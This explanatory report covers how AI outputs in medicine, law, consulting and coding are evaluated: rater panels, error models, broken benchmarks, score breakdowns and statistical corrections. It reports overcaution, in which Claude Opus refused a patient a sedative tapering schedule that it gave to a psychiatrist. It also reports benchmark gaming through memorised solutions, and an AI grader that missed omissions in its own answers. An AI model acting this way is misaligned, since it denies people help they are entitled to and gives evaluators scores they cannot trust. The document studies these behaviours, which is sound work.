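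A panel usually starts with written instructions and a few practice items. Its members then rate every item independently. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynaecology experts each rated the same 90 AI answers about human papillomavirus infection, which gave 450 sets of ratings. If the experts had discussed each answer first, the most confident speaker could have swayed the other four, and five matching ratings might have reflected only one person's opinion.

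Panels also use blinding, which hides information that could sway a rater. The researchers in the gynaecology study replaced the names of the AI models with codes. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* that this doesn't always work, because an AI answer sometimes names the model that wrote it. Raters may also recognise a model's style.

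Seeing another verdict first can sway a rater. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software engineers looked for defects in programming tasks that an automated filter had flagged. Five engineers reviewed each task, and each had to form their own view before reading the automated analysis.

The last step is adjudication, in which the panel settles its disagreements. Members can discuss an item until they agree, or pass it to someone senior. The engineers escalated both disagreements and verdicts they were unsure of. Evaluators should keep the original ratings and report how well the members agreed, since the adjudicated verdicts don't show how often they disagreed.

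*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people and AI models mark errors in English-to-Russian translations, provides some indirect evidence that adjudication improves a reference. The researchers gave an AI evaluator a few annotated translations to imitate. Examples from the annotators of a large evaluation campaign lowered its F1 from 39.3, its score without examples, to 37.0, and examples from single experts made little difference. Only examples that several experts had discussed and agreed on consistently improved the score. However, the scoring used annotations made under the same protocol as the agreed examples, so part of the improvement may come from the evaluator learning that protocol's conventions.

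### Estimating raters' errors without an answer key

Adjudication takes experts' time and doesn't measure how reliable each panel member is. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates from the ratings alone.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose physicians A, B and C each mark the same notes as faulty or clean, and each is right equally often on both kinds of note. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

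agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Three physicians form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose A and B agree on 77% of the notes, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24, so

(2a − 1)² = 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81,

and a is 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.80 for B and 0.70 for C. (This takes the positive square root, which assumes that the physicians do better than guessing.)

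The full Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a separate sensitivity and specificity, and finds them by repetition:

1. Start with the majority verdict on each note as a provisional answer.
2. Use the provisional answers to estimate the share of notes that are faulty and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each note is faulty.
4. Treat these probabilities as the new provisional answers, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

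Step 3 gives more weight to better raters. Suppose 10% of notes are faulty, A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and B and C each have 60% and 80%. A flags a note that B and C pass. Those three verdicts on a faulty note have a probability of 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and on a clean note 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064. The probability that the note is faulty is therefore

(0.1 × 0.152) / (0.1 × 0.152 + 0.9 × 0.0064) = 0.73.

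Under a majority vote, this note would count as clean. If instead B and C flag a note that A passes, that note would count as faulty, but the model's estimated probability of a fault is only 5%.

All of this assumes that raters err independently, meaning that, given the true state of a note, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. Suppose A is right 95% of the time, while B and C trained together and make exactly the same mistakes, so both are right on the same 80% of notes. B and C always agree with each other, and each agrees with A on 77% of notes. The equations above then give B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 77%, so the method ranks the best rater last.

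Raters can share mistakes for ordinary reasons. If transcription software drops the word "not" and every physician works from that transcript, they will probably all accept the same false statement. AI raters also share mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading AI judges from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

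The calculation usually gives plausible accuracies for three raters whether or not the assumption holds. If there are more raters, an evaluator can look for pairs that agree more often than the model predicts. The evaluator can check more directly by planting faults in a small set of notes and seeing whether a rater with an estimated accuracy of 100% misses any.

### What an imperfect reference does to a score

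Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes are faulty, and the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which would be good for a busy expert.

| | Reference: faulty | Reference: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A perfect automatic checker flags exactly the 100 faulty notes. The evaluator sees only the reference's verdicts, which mark 135 notes as faulty. The checker flagged 90 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 90 / 135, or 67%. Its other 10 flags look like false alarms, but they are real faults that the reference missed.

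A second checker that makes the same mistakes as the reference, flagging the same 135 notes, would score 100% on both sensitivity and specificity. But it would miss 10 faults and raise 45 false alarms, so the test would rank the worse checker first. Measured error therefore depends on both the system and the reference, and a published figure of 67% could come from a poor checker, a poor reference or both.

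For a perfect checker, the measured sensitivity is

πS / [πS + (1 − π)(1 − T)],

where π is the share of items that are truly faulty, S is the reference's sensitivity and T is its specificity. It falls quickly as faults become rarer. With the same reference, a perfect checker would appear to catch 89% of faults if 30% of notes were faulty, but only 27% if 2% were. Serious errors tend to be rare, so measurements of them suffer most.

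The formula also suggests where to use an expert's time. Raising the reference's specificity from 95% to 99% would lift the perfect checker's measured score from 67% to 91%, while raising the reference's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would lift the score only to 69%. The score is low mostly because the reference wrongly flags clean notes as faulty. A second expert can find these mistakes by rechecking the 135 flagged notes, without reading the other 865.

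An evaluator who knows the reference's error rates can correct the overall fault rate. The reference flags 13.5% of all notes, including 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, so the true fault rate is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. The correction doesn't identify which notes are faulty, and measuring the error rates requires a better reference for at least a sample of the notes.

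### How far experts agree

Popov and colleagues had three professional linguists independently mark the errors in each of 600 English-to-Russian translations. They used two of the linguists as references and compared the third's marks with those of each reference. Two marks counted as the same error if they overlapped by at least one character, which is a generous rule. The table gives the same comparison for less qualified people and for AI evaluators.

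| Who marked the errors | Professional's marks that they also found | The same, for major errors | Their own marks that matched the professional's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| Bilinguals without translation training, shown two translations together | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| The same kind of bilinguals, shown one translation at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
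| Annotators from a large evaluation campaign | 12.3% | 26.6% | 61.9% |
| Earlier types of automatic evaluator (six tested) | 18.3–27.8% | 33.5–49.5% | 36.4–54.8% |
| ORBIT-SC (one AI model) | 51.5% | 74.7% | 46.2% |
| ORBIT-MC (three AI models, with merged reports) | 60.3% | 82.0% | 45.8% |

A professional checking a translation finds fewer than half of the errors that another professional marks. The translations that Popov and colleagues used were hard to assess, because they chose passages on which candidate translations differed, and most of the errors were minor. Even so, a professional missed about a third of the major errors that another marked.

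If every mark is a genuine error and the linguists work independently, one linguist finds about 47% of the errors, two together find 1 − 0.53² = 72%, and three find 85%. For major errors, two linguists would find 88%. These figures are optimistic because some errors are harder to see than others, so linguists tend to miss the same ones. But some marks are matters of taste on which reasonable linguists may differ, which would make the figures too low.

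Quick annotation misses many more errors. The professionals typically spent 14 minutes on a passage, while the evaluation campaign's annotators spent about 68 seconds. The annotators made few marks, and the professionals confirmed most of them. The annotators' marks are therefore a reasonable guide to where errors are, but an unmarked passage may still contain several.

The earlier automatic evaluators find fewer errors than a professional does, but the two ORBIT evaluators, which Popov and colleagues designed, find more. The comparison measures only the overlap with one linguist's marks, so it doesn't show that ORBIT is better than a linguist. ORBIT-MC also marks about a quarter more errors than the third professional, which makes it easier to match another linguist's marks. Popov and colleagues chose ORBIT's design partly by results on these same translations, although ORBIT also found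 more errors than a second human annotator did in tests on English–German and Chinese–English translations.

In a further test, ORBIT appeared worse when judged against a different reference. On English–Italian translations, only 11.6% of ORBIT-SC's marks matched the reference, down from 46.2%. Popov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reference annotators, who used Error Span Annotation and marked far fewer errors. The different language may also have mattered, but a second human annotator reached only 20.3% on the same material, so the reference was hard for anyone to match.

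Clinicians disagree about AI health advice as well. In October 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues published a rubric with ten dimensions, including accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy. Fifteen medical practitioners, pharmacists and oncologists tried it on 250 items in four settings, ranging from patients' questions on Reddit to letters between doctors. Three or four of them rated each item on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The scale had no neutral option, but they could answer "not applicable".

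Two clinicians gave exactly the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the setting. When the researchers merged the rating scale's two levels of agreement and its two levels of disagreement, the clinicians matched 59.3% to 79.6% of the time. Many of their differences were therefore in degree, but in at least one setting they still gave different verdicts on about 40% of ratings. Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement, gives partial credit for near misses and is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided ratings, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

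Under the rubric, clinicians had to imagine an expert's ideal response before rating the real one. Eight of the fifteen later said they were only "somewhat confident" in doing this. Some of their disagreement may have come from comparing the same response with different imagined ones. A written reference answer would remove that source of disagreement, but it has to be a good answer. On nine of the ten dimensions, clinicians gave negative ratings to at least 45% of the Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians. The researchers didn't verify the physicians' credentials and don't treat the replies as formal medical care, so the ratings don't measure how good physicians are, but they are a reason for caution about using whatever expert answer is available.

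### Answer keys that turned out to be wrong

Formal checks avoid disagreements between raters, but the checks can contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. An AI model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and then a program runs tests the model hasn't seen. The set came from a quality check in 2024, when three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to filter out the defective ones.

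OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

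The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 defective tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so if nobody could fairly pass those 82 tasks, there was very little room for real improvement. The audit also couldn't find tests that are too easy to pass, since models don't fail those tasks.

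A model can still pass a defective test if its training data included the solution. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the task description, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced that parameter. Solving a task like this is better evidence that a model memorized the solution than that it can program well.

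OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken, and the panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the count leaves out defects that the filter missed. They may also have expected to find defects, and giving them some unflagged tasks would have tested for this.

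The best models had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Memorisation could explain some of these passes, but so could tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level, and a program compares each submitted answer with a stored one. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, had expert mathematicians review every problem. Second reviews of a random sample then found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier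 4 (v2)* describes the version released that June, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

The earlier and later figures may not count the same defects. The gap is probably also due to the difficulty of the problems, since a typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A reviewer who only reads a solution can miss a mistake that would be found only by solving the problem again. In the hardest tier, the update changed or removed 19 of 50 problems. If all 19 had a wrong stored answer, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%.

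Human labels can also become unreliable when researchers turn them into a benchmark. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew their first version of *JudgeSense* after reviewers found faults. One of its instructions reversed the meaning of yes and no, so an AI judge that read it correctly looked inconsistent. The rebuilt version drew its labels from established collections of human judgements, but at first it had new faults, including answers with contradictory labels. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that no check caught a defect it wasn't designed to find. They now run 32 automatic checks on each release.

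Bellibatlu and colleagues also used only passages that a person had read and rejected as the "irrelevant" option in items that compare two passages' relevance to a query. Benchmark designers often make the mistake of taking this option from documents that nobody has assessed, some of which turn out to be relevant.

The reference scores for coherence still have a weakness. Each summary's score is the average of three experts' ratings on a five-point scale, rounded to a whole number, so ratings of 3, 3 and 5 produce a score of 4, which none of the experts chose. The most accurate of 25 AI judges matched the reference on 45.2% of summaries, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it on 34.8%. The best judge's low agreement could be due to the judges or the reference, and testing more judges against the same reference wouldn't show which.

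## Errors that appear only when results are broken down

Even when the reference is sound, two answers can lose the same number of points for faults that need different fixes. Researchers in medicine, law and consulting have measured several kinds of fault that a total score does not reveal.

### Omissions and false statements

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 language models on nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. They used the records of 405 patients at two Chinese hospitals and divided care into six phases, from the first investigations to follow-up. At each decision point, they gave the models only the information the doctors had by then. The resulting 941 test cases each have about 19 criteria, such as whether a response recommends screening for hepatitis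 B before treatment.

For three of the five dimensions, including the quality of decisions, an AI judge marked each criterion as met, partly met, omitted or wrong. The score for a dimension is

100 × (met + 0.5 × partly met − 0.5 × wrong) / number of criteria,

and any result below zero counts as zero.

A wrong statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, but the score doesn't show which occurred. With ten criteria, a response that meets seven and omits three scores 70, and so does one that meets eight and gets two wrong. A response that gets everything wrong receives the lowest score, the same as an empty response.

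The separate counts are much more informative. This table covers the criteria for decisions, pooled over all 30 models.

| Phase of care | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First investigations | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging (how far the cancer has spread) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Every model scored below its own average on staging. The models nearly always named a stage, but it was often wrong. Some treated lymph nodes with no clear sign of cancer as cancerous, and others misapplied the rules for combining findings into a stage. A developer who saw only the low score might ask for fuller answers, which would not address these errors. Almost none of the first investigations the models recommended were wrong, but the models left out blood tests, hearing checks and dental checks. A doctor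 who reviewed only the recommendations would probably approve them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a more detailed request that listed the components they wanted. Decision scores rose in 50% of treatment cases, where omissions had outnumbered errors. In staging, 62% of scores stayed the same and slightly more fell than rose. This fits the idea that a checklist helps with omissions but not with misapplied rules, although in the first investigations, where omissions were most common, 40% of scores rose and 34% fell. With the longer requests, the score for keeping to the facts in the record fell in 28 of the 30 models.

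The AI judge gave the same mark as a physician 80% of the time, and physicians matched one another 84% of the time. The researchers deliberately added uncommon situations, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often a model would make these mistakes in a clinic.

Omissions also cause most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of questions that primary care doctors send to specialists. Models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. A hypothetical adviser who never recommended anything would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), omissions account for more than 80% of the benchmark's severe errors, so a safety test that looked only for bad recommendations would miss most of them.

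A test that scores only what an answer states can favour the less helpful answer. Gringras (2026) scored harmful statements and harmful omissions separately on 60 clinical scenarios in *IatroBench*. In one, a patient with ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, and no doctor willing to prescribe more, asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five graded responses, though it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to find a prescriber. When a psychiatrist asked about a similar patient, it gave a schedule every time. Two of the five responses to the psychiatrist lost marks for harmful statements, so a test of statements alone would have marked those two down and given none of the five credit for including a schedule.

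Even a separate score for omissions can miss them. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses in that example, including its own. A second AI judge found no harmful omission in 86.6% of the responses where the first had found one, and two physicians using the second judge's rubric agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras blames this rubric, which limits the penalty for a refusal that directs the user to practical help.

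A breakdown by error type can also mislead, because one type's share of the errors can rise while its number falls. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared single models with "councils" of models that discuss a case. Omissions made up 60.4% of the councils' harmful responses and 44.5% of the single models'. But councils of leading commercial models gave harmful responses about 19% of the time, compared with 33% for the same models alone. If the pooled omission shares apply to these models, harmful omissions fell from about 15% of responses to 11%, a smaller drop than for other harms, which fell from about 18% to 8%.

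### Thorough answers and precise answers

Omissions can coexist with the opposite fault, in which an answer covers everything necessary but adds unsupported claims. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) developed a method called DeCE to separate the two faults. They applied it to 224 questions about American law, each with a reference answer by legal editors that distinguishes required information from merely helpful information.

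An AI judge makes two passes through each answer:

1. It splits the answer into separate claims and checks each against the reference answer. The share with support is the precision.
2. It turns the required information into a checklist and checks whether the answer covers each entry. The share covered is the recall.

In an example about medical malpractice suits in Minnesota, the reference supports four of the answer's six claims, so precision is 0.67. The answer covers three of four requirements, so recall is 0.75. ExpertLongBench also reports precision and recall, but only for entries on its checklist. DeCE counts every claim in the answer, including those on matters outside the checklist.

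The same AI judge also gave each answer a single grade from 0 to 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.56 and got the top grade for 71.3% of its answers, compared with 17.0% for Legal Llama, a smaller model that the researchers had trained further on legal texts. From these grades, a law firm would conclude that Gemini's answers are usually excellent and that specialised training does not make up for using a weaker model.

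When recall and precision were scored separately, Gemini's median recall was about 1 and its median precision about 0.42, so more than half of the claims in a typical answer had no support in the reference. Legal Llama had the highest precision of the five models, about 0.50, but left out more of what the question required. The single grade favoured Gemini partly because the grading instructions reserve the top grade for answers with all the required information. A firm that uses Gemini can therefore expect complete drafts with many claims to verify. Switching to Legal Llama wouldn't reduce that checking much, since about half of its claims also lacked support, and someone would have to look for missing information as well.

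An unsupported claim may still be true, because several court decisions can establish the same rule and a reference answer may list only some of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this can make precision look worse than it is. A lawyer would have to check a sample of the unsupported claims to determine whether the model or the reference is at fault.

To compare DeCE with the single grade, the researchers combined precision P and recall R into a measure that gives recall more weight:

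F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The Minnesota answer gets 0.73. Legal experts scored 100 answers for precision and recall, and their F2 had a correlation of 0.78 with DeCE's F2 but only 0.35 with the single AI grade. When the experts gave single grades, the AI's single grade had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs and DeCE only 0.46. Each method agreed better with the experts when they scored in the same way it did. DeCE's clearest advantage was over GPTScore, another judge that scores precision and recall. The two tied at 0.69 on precision, but on recall DeCE reached 0.80 and GPTScore 0.56.

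### Full marks with something missing

An output can get the highest overall rating while missing part of what the user wanted. For *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Peng (2026) wrote 30 requests for travel plans, business analyses and technical documents. Each specified eight things, including the purpose, the audience and the method. Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, which produced 2,880 outputs. An AI judge gave each output an overall mark from 1 to 5. It then scored how well the output matched each specification, and a weighted average of these scores ran from 0 to 1.

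Of the Chinese outputs, 25.7% scored 5 overall but below 0.8 for the match, as did 58.6% of the 634 English outputs with both scores. One business analysis got full marks overall although it used neither of the two analytical methods in the full request. The separate scores show what to add, but someone who saw only the overall score would send the analysis to the client as it was.

In seven of the eight versions of each request, Peng deleted one specification from the prompt and then scored the output against the full version, so these percentages don't measure how often models ignore instructions. The business analysis lacked its methods because the prompt no longer mentioned them. Peng wanted to know how models fill such gaps, and found that they usually include the right kind of section but fill it with content the user didn't want. The practical lesson applies to prompt writers more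 than to model developers.

Peng also had two people rate 60 outputs. They gave an average of 3.12 to the 25 outputs that had full marks of 5 from the AI judge but a poor match. Peng presents this gap of 1.88 points as confirming the deficits. But the two people gave an average of only 3.90 to outputs with full marks and a good match, so more than half of the gap is ordinary leniency by the AI judge, and only about 0.8 of a point is associated with the poor match. Even this is uncertain, because the two people's overall marks agreed hardly better than chance (kappa of 0.006). A firmer result is that the AI judge gave 5 to 84.7% of the Chinese outputs, too many for its overall mark to separate good work from bad.

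### Good work with a disqualifying fault

Some faults make work unusable, however good the rest is. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three research agents, which are AI systems that search the web, read files and write reports, on 70 management consulting tasks. Former consultants marked each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, correct execution and format. Each response also had to pass about 15 yes-or-no checks written for the task.

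A response is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

- It has no zero on any criterion.
- Its average over the five criteria is at least 2.5.
- It passes at least 80% of the checks.

The researchers also calculated a score out of 100, half from the criteria and half from the checks. A strict version gives zero to any response that scores zero on any criterion.

| | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
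|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Average strict score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Responses with a zero | 7 of 70 | 21 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Acceptable responses | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

Fewer than one in six of o3's reports was acceptable, although its average score of 61.5 would suggest reports that need some editing. Its average is well ahead of the other two, but the differences in acceptance are small enough to be due to chance, so a consultancy that wants finished reports has little reason to prefer any of the three. If it plans to have staff repair the drafts, the scores of zero matter more.

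Claude scored zero for data integrity on 22 of the 70 tasks. In a report on delivery riders in India, it cited a data sheet for an electronic component and two programming questions about reading spreadsheet files. The links lead to real pages, so checking only that they work would not reveal the problem. Good presentation is also a poor guide to such faults, since data integrity and format had the weakest correlation of any two criteria, at 0.45.

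Another 12 responses passed enough of the checks and scored at least 2 on four criteria, but scored below 2 on the fifth. The weak criterion was execution in five responses, data integrity in four and format in three. A new layout might fix the three with format problems, but it wouldn't fix a report with invented figures.

The acceptance rule is less strict about single faults than it appears. The condition about zeros has no effect, because a response with one zero can average at most 12 / 5 = 2.4, below the required 2.5. Asthana and colleagues report that the condition caught no extra cases and keep it as a safeguard for future data, but it can't catch any while that requirement stands. A response with four 3s and a 1 for data integrity averages 2.6 and can pass. So can one that fails three of its 15 checks. In one of the tasks, a single wrong revenue figure would undermine an investment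 of about €4.5 billion, yet a response could fail the check on that figure and still pass. A separate minimum for data integrity and a list of checks that no response may fail would close both gaps.

Averages within a single dimension can hide serious faults too. In the cancer study, one version of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 95.1 for safety in the treatment phase but broke at least one safety requirement in 26.6% of cases. Most cases have several such requirements, so one failure lowers the average only a little. A hospital needs to know the share of patients with a violation as well as the average.

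### Right answers without the reasons for them

Checking only the conclusion can reward a system that reached it by luck. In one of the consulting tasks, an agent must decide whether an Indian maker of car parts can win 10% of the European market in five years. The right answer is no, because a note in the client's files restricts the company to exports, which could bring in at most 3,050 crore rupees against a target of 4,350 crore (a crore is ten million). An agent that missed the note but underestimated the size of the market could also answer no. The same method might lead it to approve a bad investment for the next client. Separate checks on the method of entry, the market size and the achievable revenue would reveal both errors.

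Zhang and colleagues scored medical decisions separately from the use of evidence in the patient's record. In the treatment phase, GPT-5.1 scored 94.3 for decisions and 82.6 for evidence, while Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, scored 69.3 and 90.6. GPT-5.1's answers included fewer of the relevant facts, so a doctor checking its advice would have to look up more of them. The decision scores alone don't show this difference. GPT-5.1 may have considered facts it didn't mention, so its lower evidence score doesn't prove that its reasoning was unsound.

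A model can also use evidence well but make poor decisions. In the first investigations, HealthGPT-Pro-4B, a small medical model, scored 93.1 for evidence, nearly as high as GPT-5.1, but only 37.3 for decisions. It found the relevant facts but failed to recommend the tests they warranted. An evaluator who took its good use of evidence as a sign of good judgement would badly overrate it.

### When a breakdown finds faults that are not there

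The more ways evaluators divide their results, the more likely they are to mistake noise for a real difference. Yu and colleagues also compared results by jurisdiction. Answers about Ohio law had a recall of 0.98, while answers about Minnesota law were weak on both recall and precision. They advise more confidence in answers about Ohio and more scrutiny of answers about Minnesota. But the 224 questions were divided among 14 groups, an average of 16 per group, and the comparison has no margins of error. All five models answered the same questions, so a few unusually hard ones about Minnesota would lower every model's score. The results justify writing more Minnesota questions, but they are weak evidence that models know less about Minnesota law.

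The usual margin of error for a pass rate p on n items is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

For a pass rate of 90% on 30 items, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points. The simple formula for this margin works poorly near 100%, and here it gives an upper limit of 101%. Wilson's method is a better approximation and gives a range of 74% to 97%. Two systems with pass rates of 90% and 80% on separate sets of 30 items are therefore statistically indistinguishable. Reducing the margin for a 90% pass rate to 3 points takes about 384 items.

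Testing many dimensions makes this worse. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. With 20 independent dimensions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Suppose an AI scribe has a true pass rate of 90% on each of 20 dimensions, and an evaluator tests each on 30 different notes. There is a 78% chance that at least one dimension will score 80% or lower. The developer may then spend a month repairing it, test again, see about 90%, and conclude that the repair worked.

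Real dimensions usually aren't independent. This lowers the chance of any false alarm, but when one occurs, it tends to affect several dimensions together. For the same reason, a single event can look like a pattern. In the consulting study, o3 got exactly seven zeros on each of the five criteria, and only seven of its responses had any zeros, so each of those seven must have scored zero on everything. Asthana and colleagues interpret the even spread as a cautious way of failing, with no collapse on any one criterion. The question is therefore why seven responses failed completely, perhaps because of a technical fault, rather than why o3 was weak in five separate areas.

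### Separating real weaknesses from noise

Evaluators can prevent many false alarms by choosing which dimensions and comparisons to examine before they see any results. If they search 20 dimensions for the worst one, they will always find one, even if it scored worst only by chance. When Gringras wrote the scenarios for *IatroBench*, he also listed the actions a good response should include and marked those likely to conflict with a model's safety training. Models performed 13.1 percentage points worse for patients than for doctors on the marked actions, with no significant difference on the others. This result is more convincing because he marked the actions before seeing the scores.

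A plan made in advance also lets readers see failed predictions and departures from the plan. Gringras had predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors, and reports that the data didn't support this. With only five models to rank, a standard two-sided test could have supported the prediction only if the order had matched it perfectly. He also discloses that he used some scores from a pilot run after promising not to, which lets readers discount those results.

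Another remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 dimensions, a difference on any one of them counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) is below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

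*Holm's method* gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's method finds the first two significant, while Bonferroni finds only the first. *First, do NOHARM* used Holm's method to compare AI tools that look up medical sources before answering, and found no significant differences among them. This doesn't show that the tools are equally safe, since a larger test might find differences.

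Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences in a breakdown deserve attention. In the consulting study, Claude had the lowest average strict score, but the highest on 13 tasks that require an agent to work out which quantities to calculate (65.0, against 46.7 for o3 and 19.5 for Gemini). With five kinds of task and three pairs of agents, there were 15 comparisons. Asthana and colleagues published the size of each difference on the five marked criteria, which allows a rough calculation with ordinary t-tests. Six comparisons are significant at the 5% level, and three of them survive a Bonferroni correction: Claude's lead over Gemini on those 13 tasks, and the leads of o3 and Gemini over Claude on tasks with a rigid output format. Claude's lead over o3 on the 13 tasks doesn't survive, so this evidence doesn't justify choosing Claude over o3 for such work.

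Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes real faults easier to miss. Suppose the scribe's true pass rate on one dimension is 75%, and the evaluator uses 30 notes to test whether it is below 90%. The test detects the problem about 65% of the time without a correction, but only about 33% of the time with a Bonferroni correction for 20 dimensions. When an error would be dangerous, an evaluator may reasonably accept some false alarms and investigate every warning rather than risk missing a fault.

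Pooling is gentler than a pass-or-fail test. It moves each dimension's score towards the average, and moves it further when the scores are noisier:

adjusted score = average + B × (score − average),

where B is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variation that isn't luck. Suppose the scribe's 20 scores average 90% and have a variance of 36. With 30 notes per dimension, chance alone would produce a variance of about 30, which leaves 6 for real differences, so B = 6 / 36, or about 0.17. A dimension with a score of 77% then gets an adjusted score of about 88%. Like the weighted subscores in exam research, this can mute a real warning.

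Researchers can also pool rare events. The ophthalmology study had only 48 harmful responses in total across its councils, so it analysed them as one group. This was enough to detect the larger share of omissions, but not to show whether it occurred in every council.

The most direct remedy is to retest on new items. If the scribe's true pass rate on a dimension is 90%, a score of 80% or lower has only about a 7% chance of recurring on another 30 notes. With 300 new notes, the margin of error falls to about 3 points. The developer must not have used the new notes to make repairs, or the retest may show only that the scribe now handles those particular notes.

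A second hospital is a harder test because its patients and records differ. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's scores at the two hospitals. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.95 for decisions and 0.77 for faithfulness to the facts in the record. The same three models had the highest decision scores, in the same order, at both hospitals. A hospital can therefore rely more on the ranking for decisions than on the exact scores for faithfulness. The comparison used averages over all six phases, so the contrast between omissions in the first investigations and errors in staging still needs to be confirmed at a second hospital.

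## Using AI judges in place of experts

Retesting an AI scribe on 300 new notes means judging each note on every dimension, which is expensive when experts do it. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having clinicians evaluate one answer to a health question at $9.17, compared with about $0.12 for the most expensive AI judge tried.

AI judges are also consistent. When the five judges in the study scored the same answers three times, each agreed with its own earlier scores at an average kappa of 0.90. But a judge can consistently make the same mistake, so evaluators have to check its scores against those of experts before relying on it.

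### Validating a judge on each dimension

Validation starts with a sample of outputs that experts have scored separately on each dimension. The AI judge scores the same outputs using the same definitions, and the evaluator calculates the judge's sensitivity, specificity or kappa for each dimension.

The sample has to contain enough faults of each kind. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points takes about 62 notes with the fault in question. If a tenth of notes are inaccurate, a random sample needs about 620 notes to include that many. If only one note in a hundred has a dangerous error, the sample needs about 6,200, so the evaluator will probably have to search for such notes or plant the errors.

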